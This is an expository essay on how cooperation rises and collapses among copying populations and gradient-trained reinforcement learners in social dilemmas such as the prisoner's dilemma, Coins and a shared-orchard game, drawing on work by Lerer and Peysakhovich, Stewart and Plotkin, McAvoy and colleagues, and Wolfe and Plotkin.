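Random choices do more harm in the stag hunt. Garrido-Merchán calculates what happens if two players who hunt stag together earn 4 each, a lone stag hunter earns 1 and a hare hunter always earns 3. The players take turns revising their choice and occasionally pick the worse reply. At a moderate rate of mistakes, both hunt hare 85% of the time and both hunt stag only 12% of the time. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time both hunt hare approaches 100%. If a partner makes a mistake, a stag hunter earns 2 less than if it had hunted hare, whereas a hare hunter misses out on only 1. More training doesn't help, because the players already know what each choice earns.

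Deep learning introduces another difference. Networks usually output a score for each action, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by the same exponential formula as in multiplicative weights. The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises expected reward fastest. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, show that for symmetric matrix games it changes each logit $\theta_i$ at the rate

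$$x_i\left[(Ax)_i-x^{\top}Ax\right]$$

when a policy plays itself. This is the replicator expression, but it applies to the logits, and converting them to probabilities multiplies by $x_i$ again. As an action's probability falls from 50% to 1% in a two-action game, replicator learning slows by a factor of 25 and policy-gradient learning by a factor of more than 600, for the same payoff advantage. With two actions, both still move towards the one that earns more, so the average payoff moves in the same direction under either rule.

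Bouteiller and colleagues saw the effect of this slowdown in a simulated population of 200,000 policy-gradient learners playing rock-paper-scissors. The agents ended up in three groups, each playing one action almost exclusively. They got stuck because an agent that hardly ever plays paper learns to play it very slowly, even when most opponents play rock. A few did switch to the action that beat the largest group, which created a new largest group and kept the population cycling.

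*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, 2019) removes the extra factor with a one-line change to the algorithm, which skips the gradient through the softmax. The new method adapted faster than ordinary policy gradient when the game changed, and did better in two small versions of poker and in the card game Goofspiel. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics with Capped Implicit Exploration* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) describes a drawback of the method. An agent that learns only from the actions it samples must give a rare action extra weight whenever it tries one, which makes the updates noisier.

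Even with this correction, the replicator equation leaves out an effect of training neural networks. A network uses the same weights in many situations instead of storing separate probabilities for each, so learning in one situation can change what it does in another.

### One policy trained against its own copy

The argument about the average also works without the replicator equation, for any policy that learns by following a gradient. Let $u(\theta,\varphi)$ be the payoff to an agent with parameters $\theta$ against an opponent with parameters $\varphi$. In self-play, both have the same parameters, so the average payoff is $u(\theta,\theta)$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the agent's payoff with respect to its own parameters, and $h$ the gradient with respect to its opponent's.

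A naive learner treats its opponent as fixed, so it changes $\theta$ at the rate $g$. But the opponent is a copy and changes at the same rate. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,u(\theta,\theta)=(g+h)\cdot g=|g|^2+g\cdot h.$$

The term $|g|^2$ is what the agent would gain against a frozen opponent. It can't be negative, and it corresponds to the variance in the formula for copied strategies. The term $g\cdot h$ is what the agent gains or loses when its opponent makes the same change, and it corresponds to the covariance. In an equal-payoff game $h=g$, so the average rises at the rate $2|g|^2$. In a symmetric zero-sum game $h=-g$, and the average stays at zero.

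In the donation game, let $\theta$ be the probability of cooperating. An agent that cooperates with probability $\theta$ against one that cooperates with probability $\varphi$ earns $u=b\varphi-c\theta$, so $g=-c$ and $h=b$. The average changes at the rate

$$c^2-bc=-c\,(b-c).$$

Copying gave the same result multiplied by $x(1-x)$, because selection slows down when either strategy is rare. With $b=3$ and $c=1$, each agent gains 1 by cooperating less but loses 3 because its partner does the same. Under both copying and gradient learning, the average payoff falls when a change that helps an agent hurts its partners more than it helps the agent.

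A developer could easily miss the decline by testing each new version of the agent against the previous one and comparing its score with what the previous version earned against itself. The new version does better every time because this comparison measures only $|g|^2$.

Rewarding the agent for the sum of both players' payoffs raises the average payoff, as it does for copied strategies. The parameters then change at the rate $g+h$, so the average rises at the rate $|g+h|^2$, though it may stop at a local maximum. These results hold for exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of games.

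Separate learners in a population can come to differ, but random matching keeps their average policy close to what self-play would produce. In the hawk-dove simulations by Bouteiller and colleagues, a single self-play policy learned to mix the two actions. Most of the 200,000 separate agents became nearly pure hawks or nearly pure doves, but the population's average policy was close to the same mixed equilibrium. In their stag hunt, the large population ended up hunting hare, as did self-play agents from most starting points. The replicator dynamics predict this outcome when too few agents hunt stag at the start.

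### Neural networks in social dilemmas

Agents can reward cooperation when a game is repeated, so one might expect self-play to find cooperative strategies. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned by policy gradient and could remember both players' last moves. Each game had a 5% chance of ending after every round, so it lasted 20 rounds on average, and agents began as though both had just cooperated. The strategies they could learn included tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise.

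Lerer and Peysakhovich gave mutual cooperation a payoff of 1 and mutual defection a payoff of 0. They varied the temptation to defect, $w$, and set the loss from being exploited to $1.5w$. The agents cooperated reliably only when $w$ was negative. The paper's definition of $w$ is inconsistent, but this result makes sense if $w$ is the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator. A negative $w$ would then make cooperating the better move whatever the other player did, so the game would no longer be a dilemma. Human players often learn to cooperate in experiments with similar payoffs.

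Lerer and Peysakhovich's explanation is that learners end up in mutual defection from a wider range of starting points. An untrained policy hardly responds to what its partner did, so cooperating lowers a learner's payoff now and earns it almost nothing later. They also point out that studies of copied strategies can reach a different result because a few tit-for-tat players in a large population of defectors can do well by meeting one another. Training a policy against its own copy involves no such minority. Some populations of gradient learners come to cooperate, so the failure in this experiment doesn't extend to all gradient learning.

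The same paper includes a test with larger networks in a game called Coins. Two players move around a five-by-five board on which coins of their two colours appear. Collecting any coin earns 1 point, but taking one of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points. Taking the other player's coin therefore hurts the partner twice as much as it helps the taker. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of agents on their own scores and 100 on the sum of both scores, for 40,000 games each. They then matched the resulting policies against each other, with these average scores for the row player:

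| | Against a selfish policy | Against a cooperative policy |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish policy | 2 | 109 |
| Cooperative policy | −56 | 68 |

The selfish policy does better than the cooperative one against either opponent, but two cooperative policies earn 68 each and two selfish ones only 2. The selfish agents had learned to collect coins efficiently, but this couldn't raise their average. If players ignore colour, about half the coins they take are their own, each adding 1 to the joint payoff, and half are the other player's, each subtracting 1, so the total stays near zero however fast they collect.

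Lerer and Peysakhovich had to build reciprocity into their agent to get cooperation that defectors couldn't easily exploit. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from it. When that total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough to make the departure unprofitable, then cooperates again. Two such agents earned 63 points each in Coins, and a single agent lost only 14 points against a selfish policy. A new selfish learner learned to cooperate when it trained against a fixed copy of this agent, but learned to steal coins when it trained against a fixed cooperative policy.

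### A shared resource

In Coins the harm from taking a coin is immediate, but in many real dilemmas it comes later and falls on a whole group. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies such a case in a simulated orchard. Agents earn rewards by picking apples, and an empty spot is more likely to grow a new apple when more apples are nearby. With more than four apples close by, the chance is 10% per time step. With one or two it is 1%, and with none it is zero, so an area stripped of apples stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

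Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. They received no direct reward for firing it and no direct penalty for being hit. Each agent had its own network and used Q-learning to increase its own reward. A single agent on a small map steadily improved and learned to harvest sustainably, but the average reward in a group went through three phases.

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents harvested poorly and the orchard stayed full of apples. Even at the start, when they moved at random, their average reward was close to the highest it would ever reach. Then they became skilled enough to strip the orchard, and the average collapsed. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they moved at random. From about episode 1,500, the average recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

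The agents had learned to shoot one another with a beam rather than to harvest with restraint, at first when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful too. This always kept some agents out of the game, so fewer were harvesting and the apples could grow back. In a comparison run without the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably and often used up the apples before an episode ended. An action that harms its target can therefore raise the average payoff if it also protects a shared resource.

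The recovery still fell short of what the group could have achieved. Perolat and colleagues measured the earnings of different mixtures of beam-using and non-beam-using policies from a related experiment. After 3,000 episodes of training, agents with the beam earned more in every mixture, so using it was the dominant choice. But average earnings were highest when seven agents didn't use it.

These networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units, and both studies are more than eight years old. It is still unclear whether much larger networks would go through the same three phases, or whether they would also fail to find cooperation in the repeated dilemma.

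## Why does cooperation rise and collapse when strategies are copied?

Unlike training against one's own copy, copying strategies lets cooperation get started, because a few tit-for-tat players among defectors can do well by meeting one another. But once everyone cooperates, the strategies that do best don't keep defectors out, so the population often returns to defection.

### One invasion at a time

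In this example, players repeat the donation game indefinitely, with $b=3$ and $c=1$. Mistakes keep every player's probability of cooperating between 1% and 99%. TFT therefore has $p=0.99$ and $q=0.01$, and ALLD cooperates 1% of the time. The version of GTFT used here has $p=0.99$ and cooperates after 30% of defections.

Suppose a newcomer cooperates in a share $x$ of rounds against an opponent with forgiveness $q$ and degree of reciprocity $r$. In the long run the opponent cooperates in a share $q+rx$ of rounds, so the newcomer earns, per round,

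$$b(q+rx)-cx=bq+(br-c)\,x.$$

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, point out the threshold this implies. Cooperating more pays against an opponent whose $r$ is above $c/b$, which is one third here, and costs the player money against anyone below it. Their own subject is agents that learn by gradient, but the payoffs are the same when agents copy:

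| Population | Rounds in which players cooperate | Average payoff | Next invader | Invader's payoff while rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 1% | 0.02 | TFT | 0.01 |
| TFT | 50% | 1.00 | GTFT | 1.87 |
| GTFT | 97% | 1.94 | ALLC | 1.96 |
| ALLC | 99% | 1.98 | ALLD | 2.96 |

A lone TFT player does slightly worse than the defectors around it, because it rewards their accidental cooperation. But two TFT players who meet earn 1.00 each, fifty times what two defectors earn, so TFT does better than ALLD once it makes up just over 1% of the population. Among 100 agents, three TFT players are enough, though they first have to arise by chance. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* calculates that, in a similar game, a single TFT mutant takes over a population of 100 defectors with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage.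 On average, TFT has to appear about 77 times before it succeeds.

GTFT could hardly have taken this first step. It cooperates with ALLD in 31% of rounds, loses 0.28 per round by doing so, and needs a 22% share of the population before it does better than the defectors.

TFT can't recover from mistakes. If one of two TFT players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they continue until another accident ends the cycle or makes it worse. In the long run they cooperate only half the time. GTFT cooperates after a defection often enough to end the cycle quickly. It earns more than TFT whether the opponent plays TFT (1.87 to 1.00) or GTFT (1.94 to 1.90), so it spreads from any starting share of the population.

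ALLC spreads next. It never retaliates, so it avoids even the short feuds, and it gives GTFT no reason to punish it. ALLC earns only slightly more than GTFT, 1.96 compared with 1.94. This advantage would disappear if GTFT forgave about two thirds of defections, since $r$ would then be at the threshold, though ALLC could still spread by chance. When GTFT forgives 30% of defections, selection alone raises ALLC to about 78% of the population. The average payoff rises slightly as ALLC spreads, even though the population is losing its protection against defectors. Once ALLC passes 52%, the average degree of reciprocity is below one third, and a defector earns more than anyone else.

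A defector among unconditional cooperators earns 0.98 more than they do, while each cooperator it meets loses 2.94. As defectors take over, the average payoff falls from nearly 2 to 0.02. In the three earlier takeovers, the newcomers' opponents also gained, so the covariance between a strategy's payoff and its opponents' payoffs was positive and the average rose.

The average payoff does not show when cooperation is about to collapse. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) studies ALLD, TFT and ALLC without errors, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. Any mixture of TFT and ALLC then averages 3. If a share $y$ plays TFT, a rare defector earns $5-4y$, which is more than 3 when $y$ is below one half. Populations with 60% TFT and 40% TFT therefore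 behave identically and earn the same, but defectors can invade only the one with 40%.

Theorists call this an indirect invasion, in which a harmless new strategy allows a harmful one to invade. Every finite mixture of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is vulnerable to at least one such invasion.

### What simulations found

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of reactive strategies in 1992. According to Wolfe and Plotkin's summary, these populations usually evolved towards unconditional defection, but occasionally tit-for-tat (TFT) enabled generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) to spread, and GTFT then held off the defectors. Discover magazine describes the same sequence, in which generous players need help from harsher ones, who then disappear. In that article, Sigmund cautioned that generous cooperation was not the usual outcome.

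A year later, Nowak and Sigmund found less orderly behaviour in strategies that depend on what both players did in the previous round. *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation* (1993) reports that cooperation can rise and fall periodically or chaotically, and that small, repeated invasions by mutants can change the course of evolution. Their other paper of that year, *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), reports that win-stay, lose-shift was unexpectedly successful in simulations with mutation and selection.

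Win-stay-lose-shift stops ALLC from drifting into the population. After an accidental defection, two players who use it both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Against ALLC, it keeps defecting after such an accident because defection earns a high payoff. But it cooperates with ALLD every second round, and with $b=3$ and $c=1$ it loses an average of 0.5 per round. It is therefore poorly suited to starting cooperation among defectors, though it can defend cooperation once most of the population uses it.

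Neither result shows how long a population cooperates, and that duration was the surprise in Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*. They studied finite populations of ALLD, TFT and ALLC, in which mutation kept reintroducing each strategy. In one example, a game lasts ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.1, and TFT loses 0.8 per game for monitoring its opponent. TFT players then earn 29.2 with one another, and an ALLC player among them earns 30. An ALLD player among ALLC players earns 50.

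ALLD is the only strict equilibrium here, meaning that anyone who switches away from it alone does worse. With these numbers, TFT does better than ALLD only once it makes up about 10% of the population. Selection would eliminate a smaller group of TFT players in an infinite population, but in a finite one the group can grow past that threshold by chance. Imhof and colleagues found that populations cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back, and that under some conditions they spent virtually all their time at TFT. In this example, a population that spends that much time at TFT has an average payoff close to 29.2, compared with 10 for a population of defectors.

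Randomness causes some of the cycling. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) models the oscillations as quasi-cycles, which would die out if random events did not sustain them. Toupo and colleagues studied infinite populations, where this randomness is absent. If TFT has any cost and there is no mutation, ALLD takes over. Adding mutation in a single direction, even only from TFT to ALLC, can produce a cycle that sustains substantial cooperation for some combinations of mutation rate and cost. ALLD also remains a stable outcome in that example, so the starting mixture determines whether the population reaches ALLD or the cycle.

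Imhof and Nowak returned to the full range of reactive strategies in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity* (2010). According to *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, each mutant in their method can come from anywhere in the strategy space. It replaces the resident strategy with the same probability as in a Moran process, a standard model in which one individual reproduces and another dies at each step. GTFT did not last. Wolfe and Plotkin report that the population kept moving between cooperative and uncooperative phases.

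Whether cooperation evolves depends heavily on which mutants appear. In a model with three strategies and equal mutation rates, half of all mutants in a population of defectors play TFT. If mutants differ only slightly from their parents, cooperation is much less likely to evolve. A mutant of ALLD with $p=0.1$ has a degree of reciprocity of 0.09, far below one third, and it does worse than ALLD even against others like itself. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced equal mutation rates with other reasonable assumptions and found less cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that the mutation rate, the rate at which individuals are replaced and the players' memory could each switch a population between cooperation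 and defection. It is therefore hard to interpret how often evolved agents cooperate without knowing the mutation rule used.

### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Some of these strategies are extortionate, and the donation game has a simple example. Let a player cooperate with probability 0.6 after its opponent cooperated and never after a defection. It then cooperates 0.6 times as often as its opponent. If the opponent cooperates in a share $y$ of rounds, the two payoffs are

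$$3y-0.6y=2.4y\quad\text{for the extortioner},\qquad 1.8y-y=0.8y\quad\text{for its opponent}.$$

The extortioner always earns three times as much as its opponent. The opponent can reduce the extortioner's income only by cooperating less, which also reduces its own income. An opponent that maximizes only its own payoff does best by always cooperating, which earns it 0.8.

Extortion works well against a single opponent that adapts, but in a large population extortioners also meet each other. Each then cooperates only 0.6 times as often as the other, so cooperation falls to zero and both earn nothing.

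Extortioners also do badly in large populations of GTFT players, even though they outscore GTFT in every pairing. Without errors, an extortioner earns 1.24 against GTFT and GTFT earns 0.41, but two GTFT players earn 2 each. If a single extortioner joins a group in which everyone plays everyone else, it earns more than the GTFT players' average in a group of two or three. In a group of four, the GTFT players average 1.47, which is more than the extortioner earns. In a large population their average is close to 2, and copying removes the extortioner.

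GTFT can invade a population of extortioners because a GTFT player among them earns 0.41, while they earn nothing from one another. The GTFT player loses to each extortioner it meets, but its strategy still spreads because agents choose whom to copy by comparing earnings across the whole population.

GTFT forces a relation of its own, measured from the other end. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, give a general equation that covers both kinds of strategy. In the cases considered here it reduces to

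$$s_Y-\kappa=\chi\,(s_X-\kappa),$$

where $s_X$ is the payoff of the player who enforces the relation and $s_Y$ is the opponent's. For the extortioner, $\kappa$ is the payoff for mutual defection, which is 0, and $\chi=1/3$. For GTFT, $\kappa$ is the payoff for mutual cooperation, which is 2, and $\chi$ is about 0.48. If an opponent's defections leave it 1 short of full cooperation, GTFT falls about 2.1 short. It can never outscore its opponent, and it does well only because it and its copies lose nothing when they meet.

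Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) resists defectors only while its probability of forgiving a defection is below $1-c/b$, which is two thirds here. Extortion can return if unconditional cooperators (ALLC) spread by drift, because an extortioner among them earns 2.4 while they earn 2.

### When the payoffs evolve too

So far, $b$ and $c$ have been fixed. Stewart and Plotkin let them evolve along with the strategies and found that the reward for mutual cooperation can keep growing while cooperation collapses.

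In their model an agent inherits both a strategy and its own payoffs. The strategy has memory one, so it consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Write $p_{cd}$ for the probability after the agent cooperated and its opponent defected, and so on. An agent chosen at random copies another with a probability that rises with the difference in payoff. Populations have 100 members and begin with $b=3$ and $c=1$. Strategies evolve alone at first, and most populations come to cooperate. Then mutations begin to change the payoffs in small steps, always along the line

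$$b=1.25\,c+1.75.$$

An agent can thus benefit more from its partners' cooperation only if its own cooperation costs more. In a cooperating population, a mutant that raises its cost by 1 raises its benefit by 1.25, so it gains 0.25 per round. Selection favours this mutant, and then the next one like it. Each step raises the reward for mutual cooperation, $b-c$, but lowers the ratio of benefit to cost, and this ratio determines which cooperative strategies can resist defectors.

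Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if selection favours no newcomer against it. A strategy that fully cooperates with its own copies ($p_{cc}=1$) is robust if

$$p_{dc}<\frac bc\,(1-p_{cd})\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{dd}<\left(\frac bc-1\right)(1-p_{cd}).$$

ALLC fails both tests at any ratio, because it always cooperates after being exploited and so $1-p_{cd}=0$. Applied to GTFT, both tests give the limit of $1-c/b$ on forgiveness. A similar pair of conditions covers strategies that fully defect with their own copies. If we treat all strategies of each kind as equally likely, the formulas give these robust shares as the payoffs move along the line:

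| Cost $c$ | Benefit $b$ | Reward $b-c$ | Ratio $b/c$ | Robust share of self-cooperating strategies | Robust share of self-defecting strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 71% | 13% |
| 2 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 2.1 | 51% | 19% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 26% | 27% |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 1.4 | 18% | 32% |

Cooperative strategies all earn the same payoff while everybody cooperates, so the population drifts among them. Most of these strategies are robust at the start, but about three quarters are not by the time the cost reaches 5. A GTFT player that forgives 30% of defections is comfortably robust at first and narrowly fails to be robust at a cost of 10. A population that falls into defection also becomes more likely to adopt a strategy that is hard to replace, and in the simulations defection came to dominate.

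The average payoff often fell too, but not always. At a cost of 10, full cooperation would yield more than twice its initial payoff, so the average drops below its original level only if cooperation falls to less than about 47% of what it was. Stewart and Plotkin report that the outcome depends on the slope of the line, which is 1.25 here. Each mutation raised its bearer's payoff when it appeared, and would have raised everyone's if behaviour had stayed the same.

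Cooperation also collapsed under weak selection, when strategies mutated in small steps, and when payoffs mutated less often than strategies. It did not collapse when benefits could grow without extra cost. Nor did it collapse when costs rose faster than benefits, because selection then favours cooperation with lower costs.

It also did not occur when an agent's mutation set the benefit that its opponents received. An agent that lowers its cost then keeps the saving, while its opponents receive a smaller benefit. Moving down the same line from a cost of 1 to a cost of 0.5 lowers the reward from 2 to about 1.9 but raises the ratio of benefit to cost from 3 to nearly 5. In that version, selfish changes to the payoffs made cooperation more common even though they reduced its value.

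Diminishing returns from mutual cooperation endanger cooperation if they push the ratio $b/c$ low enough. Along the line $b=2.9c+0.1$, returns diminish but the ratio never drops below 2.9, and about 70% of self-cooperating strategies remain robust however high the cost goes. A legal article, *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023), therefore overstates the finding when it reports that cooperation "will always collapse" under diminishing returns.

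Stewart and Plotkin's biological example is Vibrionaceae, a family of marine bacteria that release iron-collecting molecules their neighbours can also use. A mutation that improves a cell's uptake of these molecules brings it more benefit but a greater metabolic burden, much as in the model. Defectors are common in such populations, as the model predicts. Simpler models of free-riding also predict this, so the observation is weak evidence for this particular mechanism.

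In a further set of simulations, mutations could also let an exploited cooperator recover part of the benefit it had lost. Cooperation collapsed as before, but the few remaining cooperators gained from such mutations, and the recovered fraction grew. Once that fraction exceeds $c/b$, cooperating with a defector gives a higher payoff than defecting against one, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a snowdrift game, which has the same structure as hawk-dove. The populations then came to consist mostly of agents that take turns cooperating. If the whole benefit is recovered, taking turns gives each player an average of $b-c/2$ per round, more than the $b-c$ from constant cooperation. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game*, published in 2026, examines a longer route through hawk-dove games to one in which cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does.

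Players' actions can also change the game, without any mutation in payoffs. In *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019) let past actions determine which game a pair plays next, and found that cooperation could then evolve at a much lower ratio of benefit to cost. In Stewart and Plotkin's populations, by contrast, agents inherited the larger stakes whether or not their partners still cooperated.

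## Can selfish learners come to cooperate merely by changing partners?

Tit-for-tat can spread among defectors when other agents copy it. Gradient learners don't copy anyone, and two that train only against each other usually end up defecting. But McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, found that selfish learners came to cooperate fully when they changed partners at random. In a later model by Wolfe and Plotkin, every agent learns from the whole population at once, and cooperation depends on some agents learning faster than others.

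### Fixed pairs and changing partners

McAvoy and colleagues simulated 1,000 learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. Each agent had a memory-one strategy, with one probability of cooperating for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The starting probabilities came from the arcsine distribution, in which values near 0 and 1 are more likely, so many agents began with nearly deterministic rules.

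In each encounter, two agents played a repeated game that lasted 10,000 rounds on average. Each agent then calculated how small changes to its strategy would have changed its payoff against that partner, and adjusted its strategy slightly in the direction that raised this payoff most. In one arrangement, agents kept the same partner throughout, while in the other, the program paired the whole population at random before every encounter. McAvoy and colleagues ran each arrangement 100 times.

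With fixed pairs, the average payoff fell to slightly above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and stayed there. It didn't reach 1 because a few pairs learned to cooperate. With random partners, the average also fell at first, but then recovered and, after some setbacks, reached the maximum of 3. By then, after about 100,000 encounters per agent, the whole population was cooperating.

Agents changed partners only between repeated games. Within each game, a partner had thousands of rounds to respond to a defection. If agents had changed partners after every round, no partner could have responded, and defecting would always have given a higher payoff.

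The recovery didn't depend on the arcsine start or on exact gradients. When the starting probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average still came close to 3, though it took about ten times as long. McAvoy and colleagues also tried agents that tested a small random change against the current partner and kept it if it raised their payoff. With random partners, most of these populations did about as well, although some fell short of the maximum.

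In another version of the game, players could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. Each player earned 3 when both cooperated, but a defector who met a cooperator earned 9 and the cooperator lost 1, so two players who took turns averaged 4. A player who remembers the last round can do this by switching moves whenever the two players' moves differed. McAvoy and colleagues divided the 1,000 agents into separate groups and drew partners at random within each group. Groups of two mostly defected, larger groups learned to cooperate, and still larger ones learned to take turns and reached the optimum of 4.

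To test whether learning slows down in a large population, where an agent rarely meets the same partner twice, McAvoy and colleagues derived an equation for an infinite population of agents with reactive strategies. They found that the average payoff comes close to its maximum after a finite number of learning steps per agent. The equation's predictions closely matched a simulation of 1,000 agents. After 400 steps most agents were near unconditional defection, but some remained near tit-for-tat. By 3,000 steps defectors were becoming more cooperative, and by 10,000 most agents reciprocated cooperation and forgave some defections.

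### When cooperating more pays

This fall and recovery make sense given the threshold for reciprocity in the donation game. An agent gains by cooperating more only if its partner's $r$ is above $c/b$, because each extra cooperative act lowers the agent's payoff by $c$ and prompts an average of $r$ acts in return, which raise it by $br$.

The partner always gains from the agent's extra cooperation, because it receives $b$ and loses only $cr$ by responding. Suppose $b=1$ and $c=0.5$. If the partner's $r$ is 0.8, each extra act of cooperation raises the agent's payoff by 0.3 and the partner's by 0.6. If the partner's $r$ is 0.2, the agent gains 0.3 for each act it withholds, and the partner loses 0.9. So selfish learning raises both players' payoffs when partners reciprocate enough, and lowers the joint payoff when they don't.

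A learner with a reactive strategy has two numbers to adjust. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the shares of rounds in which the learner and its partner cooperate, so that $x_1=q_1+r_1x_2$ and $x_2=q_2+r_2x_1$. Differentiating the learner's payoff, $\pi=bx_2-cx_1$, gives

$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial p_1}=\frac{(br_2-c)\,x_2}{1-r_1r_2},\qquad \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial q_1}=\frac{(br_2-c)\,(1-x_2)}{1-r_1r_2}.$$

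Wolfe and Plotkin use this gradient, written here in terms of how often each player cooperates. The factor $br_2-c$ gives both parts the same sign, so $p$ and $q$ both rise when the partner is above the threshold and both fall when the partner is below it.

The other factors determine how large each push is. Because $p$ matters only after the partner has cooperated and $q$ only after it has defected, meeting a partner who nearly always defects changes an agent's forgiveness a great deal and its response to cooperation very little. The denominator reflects how two reciprocal players keep responding to each other's responses. If both have $r=0.9$, it makes the push about five times as large as when the learner has $r=0$, so reciprocal partners can have far more influence on a reciprocal learner than on a defector.

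In McAvoy and colleagues' game, which isn't a donation game, the threshold depends on how much the players already cooperate. When both mostly defect, an agent loses 1 by cooperating alone and gains 4 if its partner cooperates alone, so cooperating more raises its payoff if the partner's $r$ is above one quarter. When both mostly cooperate, an agent gains 2 by defecting alone and loses 3 if its partner defects alone, so the threshold is two thirds, and it takes more reciprocity to keep agents cooperating than to draw them out of defection.

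The same calculation explains why changing partners doesn't help in some games. In one prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. Near mutual defection, cooperating alone lowers a player's payoff by 3, while a partner's cooperation raises it by only 2. The partner's $r$ would therefore have to exceed 1.5, but $r$ is at most 1. McAvoy and colleagues found that neither fixed nor random partners efficiently reached the maximum in this game, or in a stag hunt where $r$ would have to exceed 2. More generally, they found poor results when the average of the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited was below the payoff for mutual defection, which is exactly when the required $r$ is above 1. The calculation assumes reactive strategies, whereas their agents could remember both players' moves, but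 it correctly separates the games with poor results from the others they tested.

Changing partners can also make matters worse. In the battle of the sexes, also called Bach or Stravinsky, a player who insists on its own preference earns 3 if the other gives way, and the other earns 2. If both insist, they earn 1 each, and if both give way, they earn 0. Fixed pairs quickly settled who would give way and came close to the best average of 2.5. Agents who kept meeting new partners had no such arrangement, and their average stayed lower.

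### Learners with different speeds

Wolfe and Plotkin studied the donation game with $b=1$ and $c=0.5$, so the threshold is one half. They gave 2,500 agents random reactive strategies, with $p$ and $q$ between 0.001 and 0.999. After this random start, the process was deterministic. At each step, every agent calculated the gradient of its average payoff against the entire population, and then all agents updated at once.

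In one version, every agent has a learning rate of 0.2, so it changes its strategy by 0.2 times the gradient. In the other, each agent has its own permanent learning rate between 0.01 and 0.39, with the average still 0.2. The population with equal rates ends at ALLD, with a payoff near 0, while the one with varied rates approaches GTFT and a payoff near 0.5, almost as much as everyone would earn by always cooperating.

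Forgiveness ($q$) collapses first in both populations. The average $r$ is about zero at the start, so agents get a higher payoff by cooperating less, and every agent lowers both $p$ and $q$, including any that begin at TFT. At first, neither $p$ nor $q$ falls more than about twice as fast as the other. Wolfe and Plotkin call $p$ alone "reciprocity" in this part of their analysis, since $p$ and $r$ are almost equal once forgiveness is near zero.

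When learning rates vary, the fast learners soon become defectors, while the slow ones have hardly changed. The slow learners then face opponents who nearly always defect, so they lose forgiveness ($q$) but very little of their willingness to return cooperation ($p$). In a population of only defectors, $q$ falls 999 times as fast as $p$, so a slow learner that started with a high $p$ ends up close to tit-for-tat (TFT). When rates are equal, no group lags behind, and the most reciprocal agents lose more of their reciprocity during the early decline.

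Both populations then reach what Wolfe and Plotkin call the unforgiving state, in which every agent has the minimum $q$ of 0.001 and agents differ only in $p$. At this point the population with equal rates has a higher average $p$, and so a higher average reciprocity, but the population with varied rates ends up doing better. Its values of $p$ are more extreme, with more pure defectors but also some agents close to TFT.

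Wolfe and Plotkin switched the learning rates at this stage to test how much of the outcome was already settled. Populations that had reached this stage with varied rates still reached GTFT if all their agents learned at the same, sufficiently slow rate from then on. Populations that had reached it with equal rates still ended at ALLD if their rates varied from then on. Variation therefore matters because it preserves reciprocal agents during the collapse.

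Wolfe and Plotkin's first theorem gives conditions under which the unforgiving state must lead to TFT, and others under which it must lead to ALLD, whatever the agents' learning rates. A pure defector responds least to reciprocal partners, so if the population is reciprocal enough that even a pure defector would gain by raising $p$, every other agent would too. All agents then become more reciprocal, which strengthens the incentive at the next step, and the population reaches TFT. To prove the opposite outcome, they assume that each reciprocal partner has the largest influence it could have on any agent. If agents would still gain by lowering $p$, they all become less reciprocal until they reach ALLD.

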